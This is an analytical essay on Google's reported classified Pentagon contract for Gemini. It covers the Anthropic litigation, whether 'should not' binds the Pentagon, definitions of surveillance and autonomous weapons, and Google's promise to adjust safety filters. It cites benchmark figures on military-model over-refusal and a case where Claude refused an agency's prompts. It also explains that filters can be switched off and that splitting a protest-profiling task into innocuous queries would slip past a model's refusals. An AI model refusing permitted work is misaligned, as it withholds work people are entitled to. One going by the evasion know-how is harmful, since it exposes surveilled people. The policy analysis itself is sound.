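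The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's record that described, even at a high level, how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. The judge called the company's evidence on this point "unrebutted". By August, the government had backed away from its claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in its arguments. The government's concession is better evidence than Anthropic's word because it comes from the opposing side, but it is weaker evidence than a technical inspection. No independent expert appears to have examined the classified systems for the court.

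In a later declaration, Michael said Anthropic could still affect its models after delivery, and mentioned cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work on the Pentagon's behalf and under its supervision. "No access" therefore means no access that Anthropic controls. An engineer who came in to fix a fault might happen to see how an office uses Claude, but Anthropic couldn't send that engineer to investigate a suspected violation.

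### Updates and built-in refusals

Anthropic can't change a running model, but the Pentagon will want newer ones. According to Ramasamy's evidence, Anthropic can't patch Claude and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. This contradicts Michael's memo, which warned of "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but does not run or supervise the tests. The Pentagon decides when to deploy the model.

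The developer can still change the model with each new version, and testing can't completely remove that risk. Testers only sample a model's behaviour, so they could miss a fault that appears in rare circumstances. The judge accepted that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. She saw this as a general risk of buying software and found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning it. The government's concern about vendors is reasonable for future versions, but it isn't evidence that a vendor can interfere with a model already in use.

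Secret sabotage would in any case be an unacceptable way to enforce a limit on surveillance or weapons. Whether a developer can openly use updates to enforce one is more relevant to the employees' letter. Suppose Google learned about the protest query from a newspaper and trained the next Gemini to refuse similar requests. The Pentagon's testers would probably notice the refusals, and the Pentagon could reject the new version and keep the old one, which would still answer such requests.

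Google could also withhold newer models altogether. This might hurt the Pentagon, because AI models become outdated quickly, but it would do much less harm now that the Pentagon buys from several suppliers. Explaining that approach in September, Michael told reporters that relying on one company's model was a mistake, since troops would be worse off if it fell behind the best available, Vincent reports. Withholding a model would also strain Google's whole relationship with the Pentagon, and it wouldn't stop a particular query.

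A developer has more influence through what it trains into a model before delivery. The federal appeals court in Washington relied on this kind of influence when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion in September, a month after the California judge had ruled for the company under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit wrote that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The court also cited the Pentagon's doubts about whether Claude would perform as needed, and neither point depends on Anthropic having remote access.

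In one such case in 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts without anyone at Anthropic watching. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Built-in refusals therefore give Google another way, besides supplying specialised models, to prevent some uses without seeing them. But they wouldn't reliably stop the protest query. The model can't check who the analyst is or whether a judge has approved the search. The analyst could also break the task into harmless-looking steps that don't mention a protest, first asking which phones were in a certain area on Saturday afternoon and then where those phones usually are overnight.

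Customers can also ask for a model that refuses less. Claude Gov, for example, is more willing than the commercial version to work with classified material. Google has reportedly promised to adjust its filters when the government asks, which suggests that the Pentagon expects similar flexibility from Gemini.

### What Anthropic knew about Claude's use in war

Anthropic knew in broad terms what the military used Claude for. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the uses. WIRED reported that the Pentagon also used Claude to write memos and help generate battle plans. A company can learn this much from sales meetings, contracts and customer feedback, but finding out what happened in a particular operation is much harder.

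In January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir. According to Scientific American, an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether this was true, and the question alarmed the Pentagon. Anthropic disputes that its executive meant to signal disapproval of any operation.

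The executive's question suggests that Anthropic could not look up the answer itself. The Pentagon's reaction also shows that a supplier can get into trouble for asking. In a March memo, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, apparently referring to the same episode. He listed this among the reasons Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk. A supplier that hears about this will hesitate to make even an informal enquiry.

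The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, raised the same problem with higher stakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike, and he said he did not know.

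Amodei's answer is consistent with the company's court filings but is weaker evidence. He was not under oath, he had obvious reasons to distance Anthropic from the strike, and secrecy rules might have kept him from confirming that Claude was involved even if he knew it was. His answer also doesn't show that Claude was involved. According to the reports, the military used Claude in the wider campaign, but a military that uses AI to help find targets may still choose a particular one without it. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November, according to Newsweek.

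Even so, the episode closely resembles what Google's employees feared. Anthropic knew that its model was on classified networks, and journalists had reported that the military was using it to find targets. After a strike killed children, Anthropic's chief executive said he couldn't tell the public whether the model had contributed. The company's contractual ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not have covered the strike, because a person may have approved the target. Anthropic didn't have the records it would have needed to find out whether that person had examined the target or simply accepted the software's suggestion.

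Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, described this difficulty to Scientific American before the war began. He said that human approval of a target list provides some supervision, but that the military can still come to rely on AI to choose the targets. Judging how carefully people check the list would require the model's suggestions, the intelligence behind them and a record of the human review. The developer's logs, if it had any, would probably contain only the model's suggestions.

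A developer that can't see how its model is used can also say less in its customer's favour. Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's restrictions had obstructed a military operation. That may well be true, but a company that can't see operations would often not hear of such a case. For the same reason, Anthropic's never having publicly accused the Pentagon of breaking the two bans is weak evidence that the Pentagon has obeyed them.

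According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the bans, which would have given Anthropic a form of real-time notice. Michael presented this as an attempt to gain a role in approving operations. It would have been a weak way to detect violations, because Anthropic would have heard only about uses that the Pentagon chose to disclose.

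### What is unknown about Google's set-up

Google may be better placed than Anthropic was to oversee its model, because it is a large cloud company and could run Gemini in a classified region with its own cleared staff, whereas Anthropic relied on partners to host Claude. If Gemini instead runs on air-gapped machines that the Pentagon or another contractor operates, Google could have less visibility than Anthropic would have wanted. The Pentagon might use both arrangements for different offices.

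The API access that Google mentioned to Bloomberg doesn't settle the matter, but it does let military software send Gemini thousands of requests without anyone typing them. In September an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal, had no API access, so people couldn't build AI agents on it.

Splitting a task across many requests could make misuse harder to recognise even if Google could read every request. A program that profiles protesters might use Gemini to summarise one person's movements at a time and assemble the results elsewhere. Each request would look like routine analysis, and the list of protesters would exist only in the Pentagon's software.

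But API access doesn't show where Gemini runs or who runs it. To judge what Google can see and stop, an outsider would need to know who employs the service's operators and whether its logs contain the text of requests. They would also need to know whether the contract lets Google's cleared staff search those logs for misuse, and whether those staff may suspend the service if they find any.

Google has not publicly answered these questions. If it could monitor classified use, it would have had good reason to say so when hundreds of its employees claimed it could not. Its silence therefore supports their claim, but only slightly, because the Pentagon may not allow the company to discuss how the classified systems work.

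Google probably can't see most individual uses of Gemini on classified networks, and it is unlikely to be able to halt one on its own initiative. Anthropic's experience makes this likely, and Google's documentation shows that Gemini can run without any connection to the company. The main exception would be a service run by Google's cleared staff. They might be technically able to find the protest query and shut the service down, but they would still need the Pentagon's permission to look for it and a contract that let them act.

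## What the contract's limits on surveillance and weapons require

Even if Google learned that an analyst had used Gemini to find the home addresses of protesters in Ohio, it would still have to show that the contract forbids this. The only reported limits on surveillance and weapons are in one sentence of the contract, and at least one lawyer who has examined that sentence thinks it forbids nothing.

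### The reported sentence

The Information obtained the sentence, and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reproduces it in full. It opens with "the parties agree", so it records a shared position and not only Google's. It lists "domestic mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons (including target selection)" as uses that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for", and ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control".

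The Information's single source could have got a word wrong. If the contract uses "shall" where the source reported "should", the main criticism of the sentence is wrong. Unreported parts of the contract could also change the sentence's effect, for example by defining "autonomous weapons" or by settling which term prevails when two conflict.

### Whether "should not" creates an obligation

The clearest way to ban a use in a contract is to have the customer promise not to engage in it. If the Pentagon had agreed that it "shall not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, any such use would be a breach, and Google could seek any remedy the contract or the law provided.

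A statement of purpose is weaker than a promise. Software companies often state that a product is not intended for running nuclear plants or life-support machines. A customer who uses it for these anyway hasn't necessarily broken a promise, but the company has a better defence if something goes wrong. A court may also use the statement to interpret an unclear term elsewhere in the contract.

A stated preference is even weaker. If a landlord writes in a lease that tenants "should" air the bathroom after a shower, that is advice, and the landlord would struggle to evict someone for keeping the window shut.

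In Google's sentence, "is not intended for" looks like a statement of purpose, and "should not be used for" like a preference. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, reads it this way. "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon," he wrote on the day the terms became public, according to Transformer. The Decoder reports that he told The Information the wording means these uses would be unwelcome but wouldn't breach the contract. Bullock also told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's lacks even that guarantee.

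Bullock's reading also fits the rest of the reported agreement. He points out that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. In those circumstances, the lawful-use clause would permit uses that the "should not" sentence discourages. When two contract terms seem to conflict, courts usually look for a reading that gives effect to both. Treating "should not" as advice does that, because the Pentagon can be free to do something that both parties think it should avoid.

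Google's lawyers could still argue for a stronger reading. They might start with the opening words, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to "agree" to a sentence that required nothing of it, and courts generally prefer an interpretation that gives every term some effect. They could add that "should" sometimes means more than advice in government contracting. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has long defined it as an expected course of action, to be followed unless inappropriate in the circumstances. Under that definition, the Pentagon would need a good reason for each departure.

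These arguments are reasonable but probably not strong enough. The regulation defines the word for its own purposes, and it mostly doesn't cover other transaction agreements, the type that press reports suggest Google signed. The sentence also still has some effect on Bullock's reading. If the Pentagon built Gemini into an autonomous weapon that hit the wrong building, Google could point out that both parties had agreed the model was not meant for this. The sentence may therefore be more useful for shielding Google from blame than for preventing such harm.

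Google's public statements make the contract's limits sound firmer than they are. According to eWeek, Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company remained "committed" to a consensus that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight. A casual reader could easily mistake that commitment for a contractual ban. Andreas Kirsch, then still at DeepMind, dismissed the contract's wording as "meaningless weasel words" written for public relations.

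### What counts as domestic mass surveillance

If Bullock is wrong and the sentence is binding, Google would still have to show that it covers the protest query. The first difficulty is that the sentence's grammar is ambiguous. If the closing condition about human oversight applies only to autonomous weapons, the sentence rules out domestic mass surveillance altogether. If the condition applies to both uses, the Pentagon may conduct mass surveillance as long as someone supervises it properly.

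Common Dreams, relaying a Reuters story, attached the condition to both. Crider's statement has the same word order as the contract, so it is ambiguous in the same way. The US Supreme Court has interpreted similar sentences in both ways. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), it decided that the words "involving a minor or ward", at the end of a list of sexual offences, applied only to the last offence. Five years later, in *Facebook v. Duguid*, it decided that the closing phrase of a different statute applied to both of the verbs before it.

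Reading the condition as limited to weapons better fits people's objections to these uses. People object to autonomous weapons mainly because they lack human control, whereas a programme that tracks everyone at a protest is just as intrusive when a manager reviews it. But if the Pentagon preferred the other reading, it could defend the protest query by showing that a supervisor had approved it.

The word "mass" is also unclear, because the reported sentence includes no numerical threshold. If 2,000 people attended the protest, Google might call the search mass surveillance because it covered everyone there without suspicion of any of them, while the Pentagon might call it a targeted search about a single event.

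The Pentagon could also deny that the analyst had conducted surveillance at all. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner distinguishes surveillance (collecting data) from profiling (drawing conclusions about people from that data). In the Ohio example, a data broker collected the phone locations and Gemini only analysed them. Legal experts cited by Nolan say that feeding purchased data into AI systems can amount in practice to mass surveillance, even though current law allows it. Turner's proposal avoided the problem by restricting untargeted profiling directly.

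"Domestic" could refer to where people are or to their nationality. If it refers to location, the limit would protect a French student in Ohio but not an American student in Paris, and the reverse if it refers to nationality. Neither meaning would protect a French student in Paris. Turner regrets that his February petition to Jeff Dean also asked for protection only for Americans. According to a footnote in the petition, many of the signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone but left this out of the request to improve its chances.

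### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The term "autonomous weapons" is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the lack of an agreed definition has become a serious gap as the Pentagon builds AI into its weapons.

The bracketed words, "including target selection", seem to broaden the sentence to cover a language model that picks targets, which many people wouldn't call a weapon because it fires nothing. But "selecting" a target could mean proposing it or making the final choice. The glossary in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the original version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, treated target selection as the final choice, the decision that a target is to be engaged. If Google's contract uses the phrase in that sense, the bracketed words don't cover a model that only suggests targets.

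The sentence also permits autonomous weapons that have "appropriate human oversight and control". Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, told The Information that this wording doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire, The Decoder reports. A person might instead watch the system work and step in only if something looks wrong.

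Military writers call that arrangement "human-on-the-loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of such weapons as robots that pick and attack targets while a person watches and can override them. Nobody has to approve an attack before it happens. The contract requires "control" as well as "oversight", which helps Google's side a little, but the Pentagon could reply that the ability to override a weapon is a form of control.

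### The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09

To decide what "appropriate" human oversight is, Pentagon lawyers will probably turn to Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Google's sentence closely resembles this standard and also uses the word "appropriate", but the standard doesn't make the sentence any clearer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the standard has never been clearly defined.

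As Lawfare explains, the directive determines which weapons need an extra review by senior Pentagon officials, on top of the usual checks. It doesn't ban any weapons, though people inside and outside the Pentagon often assume it does. The review happens twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields the weapon. The reviewers at the first stage include Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

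Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either the military had proposed nothing autonomous and lethal enough to trigger it, or it had waived the requirement each time. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give its reasons, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, a database of AI legislation and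 policy.

The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or its suppliers. A deputy secretary signed the 2012 version. According to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the 2023 update left the core unchanged, but Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised some of the update's new definitions.

The directive's status became less certain in 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The directive seems to have survived, since the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established policy in its July/August issue.

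On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not specify whether the new version should keep the human-judgment standard. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued the update.

Google signed in April, before this order. The reported terms don't tie the contract's wording on "appropriate" oversight to the directive, in its 2023 version or any other. If the Pentagon relaxes its standard, it could argue that the contract's standard has relaxed too. Google could answer that the parties agreed on the word in April and that its meaning didn't change when one of them rewrote its own policy. That argument is reasonable, but Google would need some evidence of what both sides understood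 by "appropriate" at the time.

### A target list approved in seconds

Suppose a military planning office connects Gemini to software that gathers drone footage, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Gemini reviews the material on several thousand buildings and proposes 40 as weapons stores. An officer sees each address on a screen with a one-line reason and a confidence score, and clicks "approve" about every four seconds until the list is finished. Aircraft strike the buildings that night.

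The example is invented, but the military has already used a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, to speed up its analysis of targets, according to the Brennan Center. Whether the planning office has respected Google's sentence depends on how strictly one reads it:

| Question | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Did Gemini select the targets? | Yes, because it cut thousands of buildings down to 40 | No, because the officer decided which ones to strike |
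| Is this use an "autonomous weapon"? | Yes, because the words in brackets add target selection to the term | No, because the software gives advice and can't fire |
| Was the human oversight "appropriate"? | No, because nobody can check the evidence in four seconds | Yes, because a person approved every target |
| Has the office respected the sentence? | No | Yes |

The loose reading can be defensible, since an officer who had spent the morning studying the same buildings might responsibly approve each one in four seconds. But if the officer first saw the addresses when they appeared on the screen, the approval adds almost nothing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can "collapse into a rubber-stamping function". The group has proposed a five-second minimum.

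An investigator would need records of the officer's review and of Gemini's reasons to tell the two cases apart. The Arms Control Association reports that a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would require such systems to keep records of their target selection data and logic. The reported terms of Google's contract include no such requirement.

Directive 3000.09 probably wouldn't trigger a senior review here. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and in this example an officer intervenes 40 times. Even without the officer, the software might escape attention. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that people still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, although software increasingly selects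 their targets. CSIS wants the update to cover that software explicitly. The bracketed words in Google's sentence already seem to cover it. On this point the sentence is broader than the Pentagon's policy as people usually apply it, which would be a real achievement for Google if the sentence were binding.

In practice, the Pentagon would choose between the two readings. The officer's commander, perhaps advised by military lawyers, would judge whether the approvals were careful enough, and both would have reason to prefer the loose reading. Google probably wouldn't know that the list existed. If it found out and objected, the Pentagon could reply that approving targets is operational decision-making, which the no-veto clause leaves to the government if it is lawful. A judge might read "appropriate" more strictly, but only if a dispute reached court. But a judge who agreed with Bullock about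 "should not" could dismiss Google's complaint without deciding whether four seconds was enough.

### What Google asked for and what it got

The little that is known about the negotiations comes from an earlier report by The Information. The final wording of the sentence covers the same two subjects as the language Google reportedly proposed, so the Pentagon evidently accepted that the contract could mention them. Google's reported proposal already included "appropriate", the vaguest word in the sentence, so the Pentagon probably did not force it on the company.

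Neither side has published a draft, so it is unclear who chose "should not". Google may have asked for "shall not" and then accepted a preference instead of a ban when the Pentagon pushed back. It is also possible that Google's own draft said "should not", in which case the company never asked for a ban.

Google negotiated under pressure. Turner writes that a Pentagon memo of 9 January gave all AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept contracts for "any lawful use". Google signed about ten weeks before that deadline. It had also weakened its position. According to press reports that Turner passed on to colleagues in February, it had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for its unclassified Pentagon work and removed some restrictions from its models.

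Turner had drafted much firmer limits on targeting and profiling, and had added less important provisions that Google could give up in the talks. There is no sign that Google put his draft to the Pentagon. He considers the final terms "near the floor of what I imagined possible". Turner was a campaigner on the losing side, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge reached a similar view from outside the company. He told Nolan that, on the available evidence, Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

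Google would now find it harder to get "should not" changed to "shall not" in the contract. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Council on Foreign Relations), the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. A single request for firmer wording might not count as repeated limitation, but a supplier that kept insisting on it could lose the contract.

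## Changing safety filters at the government's request

A safety filter can block a request whether the contract's wording is "shall not" or "should not". If Gemini declined to work out where the Ohio protesters live, the analyst would have to find another way, even if nobody at Google knew about the attempt. However, Google has reportedly agreed to help change its filters when the government asks. How much Google gave up depends on which safeguards the agreement covers and whether Google can refuse a request.

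### Why a model declines a request

The model itself may refuse certain requests because the developer trained it to. This tendency is part of the numbers that make up the model, and changing it usually takes more training, which the developer does.

The organisation that runs a service can also give the model standing instructions, which the model processes along with each request. A hospital might instruct it to discuss only medicine. The organisation can write and change these instructions without the developer's help.

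Filters are separate from both. They score a request or an answer for signs of harm and block it if the score is too high. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that doesn't directly influence how the model behaves. The model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its answer.

Google lets customers adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and "dangerous content", which includes help with harmful goods and activities. For each filter, the customer can choose how likely harm must be before it blocks the text, or turn it off. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for software developers, lists a fifth adjustable filter, for prompts written to get around the others. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models' built-in safety enough for most uses.

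Customers can't adjust every filter. Google always blocks child sexual abuse material. It also blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers or national ID numbers, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

| Safeguard | Who normally changes it | What a change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Google | Usually more training and a new version of the model |
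| Standing instructions | The customer | Rewriting the instructions |
| Adjustable filters | The customer | Choosing a threshold or turning the filter off |
| Fixed filters | Only Google could | Engineering work on the service |

This is how Google's public services work, and the classified version of Gemini may have different filters. If its filters work the same way, the Pentagon won't need Google's help to change the adjustable ones, since a customer's software can set the thresholds in the requests it sends. Google's promise would then matter mainly for the fixed filters and the trained refusals.

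The public filters would also do little to prevent the two uses that the contract discourages. None of the adjustable categories covers surveillance or the selection of military targets. The protest query contains no hate speech, and a filter might not classify a search for home addresses as dangerous. The personal-data filter comes closest, but Google's examples of personal data are account and ID numbers, and it is unclear whether a list of addresses would trigger it. Therefore, Gemini's own refusals are probably the more important barrier.

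### What Google reportedly promised

The agreement requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes this duty as helping to modify the settings and filters. Both outlets relay The Information's report.

"Settings and filters" most naturally means the software around the model. If that is all it means, Google must help change thresholds and fixed filters, but it doesn't have to retrain Gemini to refuse less. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who considers the contract's usage limits unenforceable, seems to read the duty more broadly. Nolan paraphrases him as saying that Google must remove safeguards "within the models" if they stop the government from doing something it wants to do. Those safeguards could include trained refusals, though "within the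 models" may be Nolan's wording rather than Bullock's.

A draft contract clause for civilian agencies is clearer on this point. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's civilian purchasing, proposed that an AI system "must not refuse" a government task because of its vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) then adds that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights (the numbers that make it up). Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) therefore interprets the clause as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use.

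The GSA clause shows that government lawyers knew how to exclude retraining, though it doesn't govern Google's Pentagon agreement. The reported terms of that agreement include no such exclusion, but one may exist in a part that The Information's source didn't describe.

Such a line would also be difficult to apply. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that developers build some safety mechanisms into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate or disable cleanly. Even if an engineer turned off every filter, Gemini might still refuse the task, and the Pentagon would then ask for more help.

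Google may already have agreed to work on the model itself. The Intercept found that the July 2025 prototype agreements with all four AI companies envisage "iterative refinement" of their models for areas such as intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. Refinement might just mean making Gemini better at summarising intelligence reports, and it is unclear whether the April deal amended that agreement. But Google has reportedly changed more than filters for the Pentagon before. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes press reports that the restrictions Google removed for unclassified work were "model-level" ones.

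GSA softened its draft after vendors objected. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June version replaced the March draft's licence for "any lawful Government purpose" with one limited to the work defined in the contract. The June version also generally restricts the government to the model's commercially available features. Google's reported terms with the Pentagon are closer to the March draft.

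### Why the military wants fewer refusals

Some military work involves material that a public AI service has good reason to block. An intelligence analyst translating a militant group's propaganda needs an accurate translation of its hate speech. A military doctor preparing for a chemical attack needs to know how nerve agents affect the body. A team defending a base against drones may ask about the explosives the drones carry.

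The developer of a public AI service can't tell a doctor from a poisoner, so it may reasonably refuse both. On a classified network, every user has a security clearance and the Pentagon knows who they are. This removes one of the main reasons for caution, although a clearance doesn't guarantee that someone will use the model properly.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for 31 public and three military models on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Outright refusal rates reached 98.2%, and deflection rates reached 21.3%.

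In a second test, by contrast, models refused far less often, and only rarely. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions, mostly about the law of war, the rules on when troops may use force, and military ethics. Gemini 2.0 almost never refused and averaged 95.4% correct answers. Other models were less consistent, and DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine of the twelve categories.

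The difference probably comes largely from the questions. Johns and colleagues asked about military rules and reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violence, so that models would not refuse simply because of violent words. Their test may therefore understate how often models refuse in real military work. Even so, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to set off refusals in two of the models. The refusals also tended to come on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may attack or how they should treat detainees.

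These results support changing some safeguards at the Pentagon's request. They give weaker support to a promise as broad as Google's, because the Gemini model in the second test could already discuss military law without special treatment. Neither test shows how often a current Gemini model refuses legitimate classified work.

Developers already make versions of their models for classified work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, says they also refuse less when used for military operations and threat analysis. The company also changed its usage policy to let agencies use Claude to analyse lawfully collected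 foreign intelligence, which civilian customers may not do.

Anthropic wanted to show the court how far it had accommodated the military, but its earlier product announcement had already made much the same claim. Neither document gives refusal rates, so it's unclear how large the difference is. Vincent reports that the Pentagon describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil, which joined the Pentagon's unclassified portal in August, as "tailored to warfighter needs". There seem to be no public figures on how often ChatGPT Mil or Google's Gemini for Government refuses requests.

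A developer can reduce refusals without accepting every lawful use, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It made the model more willing to do military work but still insisted on its two contractual bans. Anthropic decided which refusals to remove after hearing from its government customers, whereas Google has reportedly agreed to help change its safety filters whenever the government asks.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

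The Pentagon has asked at least one company for a model that would rarely refuse. The Intercept obtained an updated version of OpenAI's July 2025 prototype contract, labelled "P00003", through its public-records lawsuit. The contract's deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defines these models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

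The document doesn't explain what the problem sets are or which requests the models should stop refusing. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day. Both sides deny that this version contained the phrase.

The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. It then checked whether this document was final, and the government's account changed several times:

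1. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that it was the signed contract.
2. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
3. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the Pentagon's research chief, told the reporters there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released file and the real contract. He suggested that it could be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
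4. Days after the original confirmation, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss later said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to it and that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft. "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it," he said. Neither side gave The Intercept the signed text.

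OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since contracts go through many drafts and agencies sometimes release the wrong file. But the lawyer's first answer is some evidence against it, because it answered the specific question of whether this was the signed version. The later retraction could have been an honest correction or a response to OpenAI's objection.

Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon proposed the phrase. Bliss's statement covers only one phrase in OpenAI's active contracts, so it doesn't rule out a similar term worded differently, or one in another company's contract. OpenAI's contract of 27 February for classified networks has a section with the same heading on refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of the section's text.

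Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal rates" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The phrase could instead mean that the models should stop refusing legitimate requests by mistake, but the definition doesn't limit the reduction to mistaken refusals. A model could meet it by helping with nearly everything, which supports Khlaaf's more literal reading.

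The episode is only indirect evidence about Google, since no released document shows the Pentagon asking for the same thing from Gemini. But it makes the broad reading of Google's promise more believable. If the Pentagon wanted another supplier's models to refuse as little as possible, it probably wouldn't see Google's promise to change its filters as just a way to fix a few translation errors.

### When a change helps a discouraged use

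Suppose a Pentagon office is tracing foreign agents who travel on forged papers. Gemini's personal-data filter keeps blocking answers that contain national ID numbers, so the office asks Google to remove it. The request is sensible, and Google agrees. If the change applies to the whole network, the filter will also no longer stop the analyst with the phone-location records from getting profiles of the Ohio protesters that include their ID numbers. Google would then have helped remove a barrier to domestic surveillance, even though no one requested the change for that purpose.

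A direct request would be harder for Google. If Gemini refused to identify the protesters and the Pentagon asked Google to help stop the refusals, Google could point out that both parties had agreed the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance. It could argue that it is required to adjust the filters only for intended uses.

The Pentagon could reply that the sentence on surveillance expresses a preference, while the filter duty is an obligation. Bullock told Nolan that Google's terms let the government do whatever it wants as long as it is lawful. If he is right, the contract obliges Google to assist with a use that it discourages. The Pentagon could also treat a refusal to change the filters as an attempt to veto an operational decision, which the no-veto clause reportedly rules out.

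Google's argument has some chance, because courts try to read a contract's terms together, and a statement of purpose can narrow a vague duty. But Google would have to be willing to make it against a major customer, and Google might be the only party outside the government that knew about the request.

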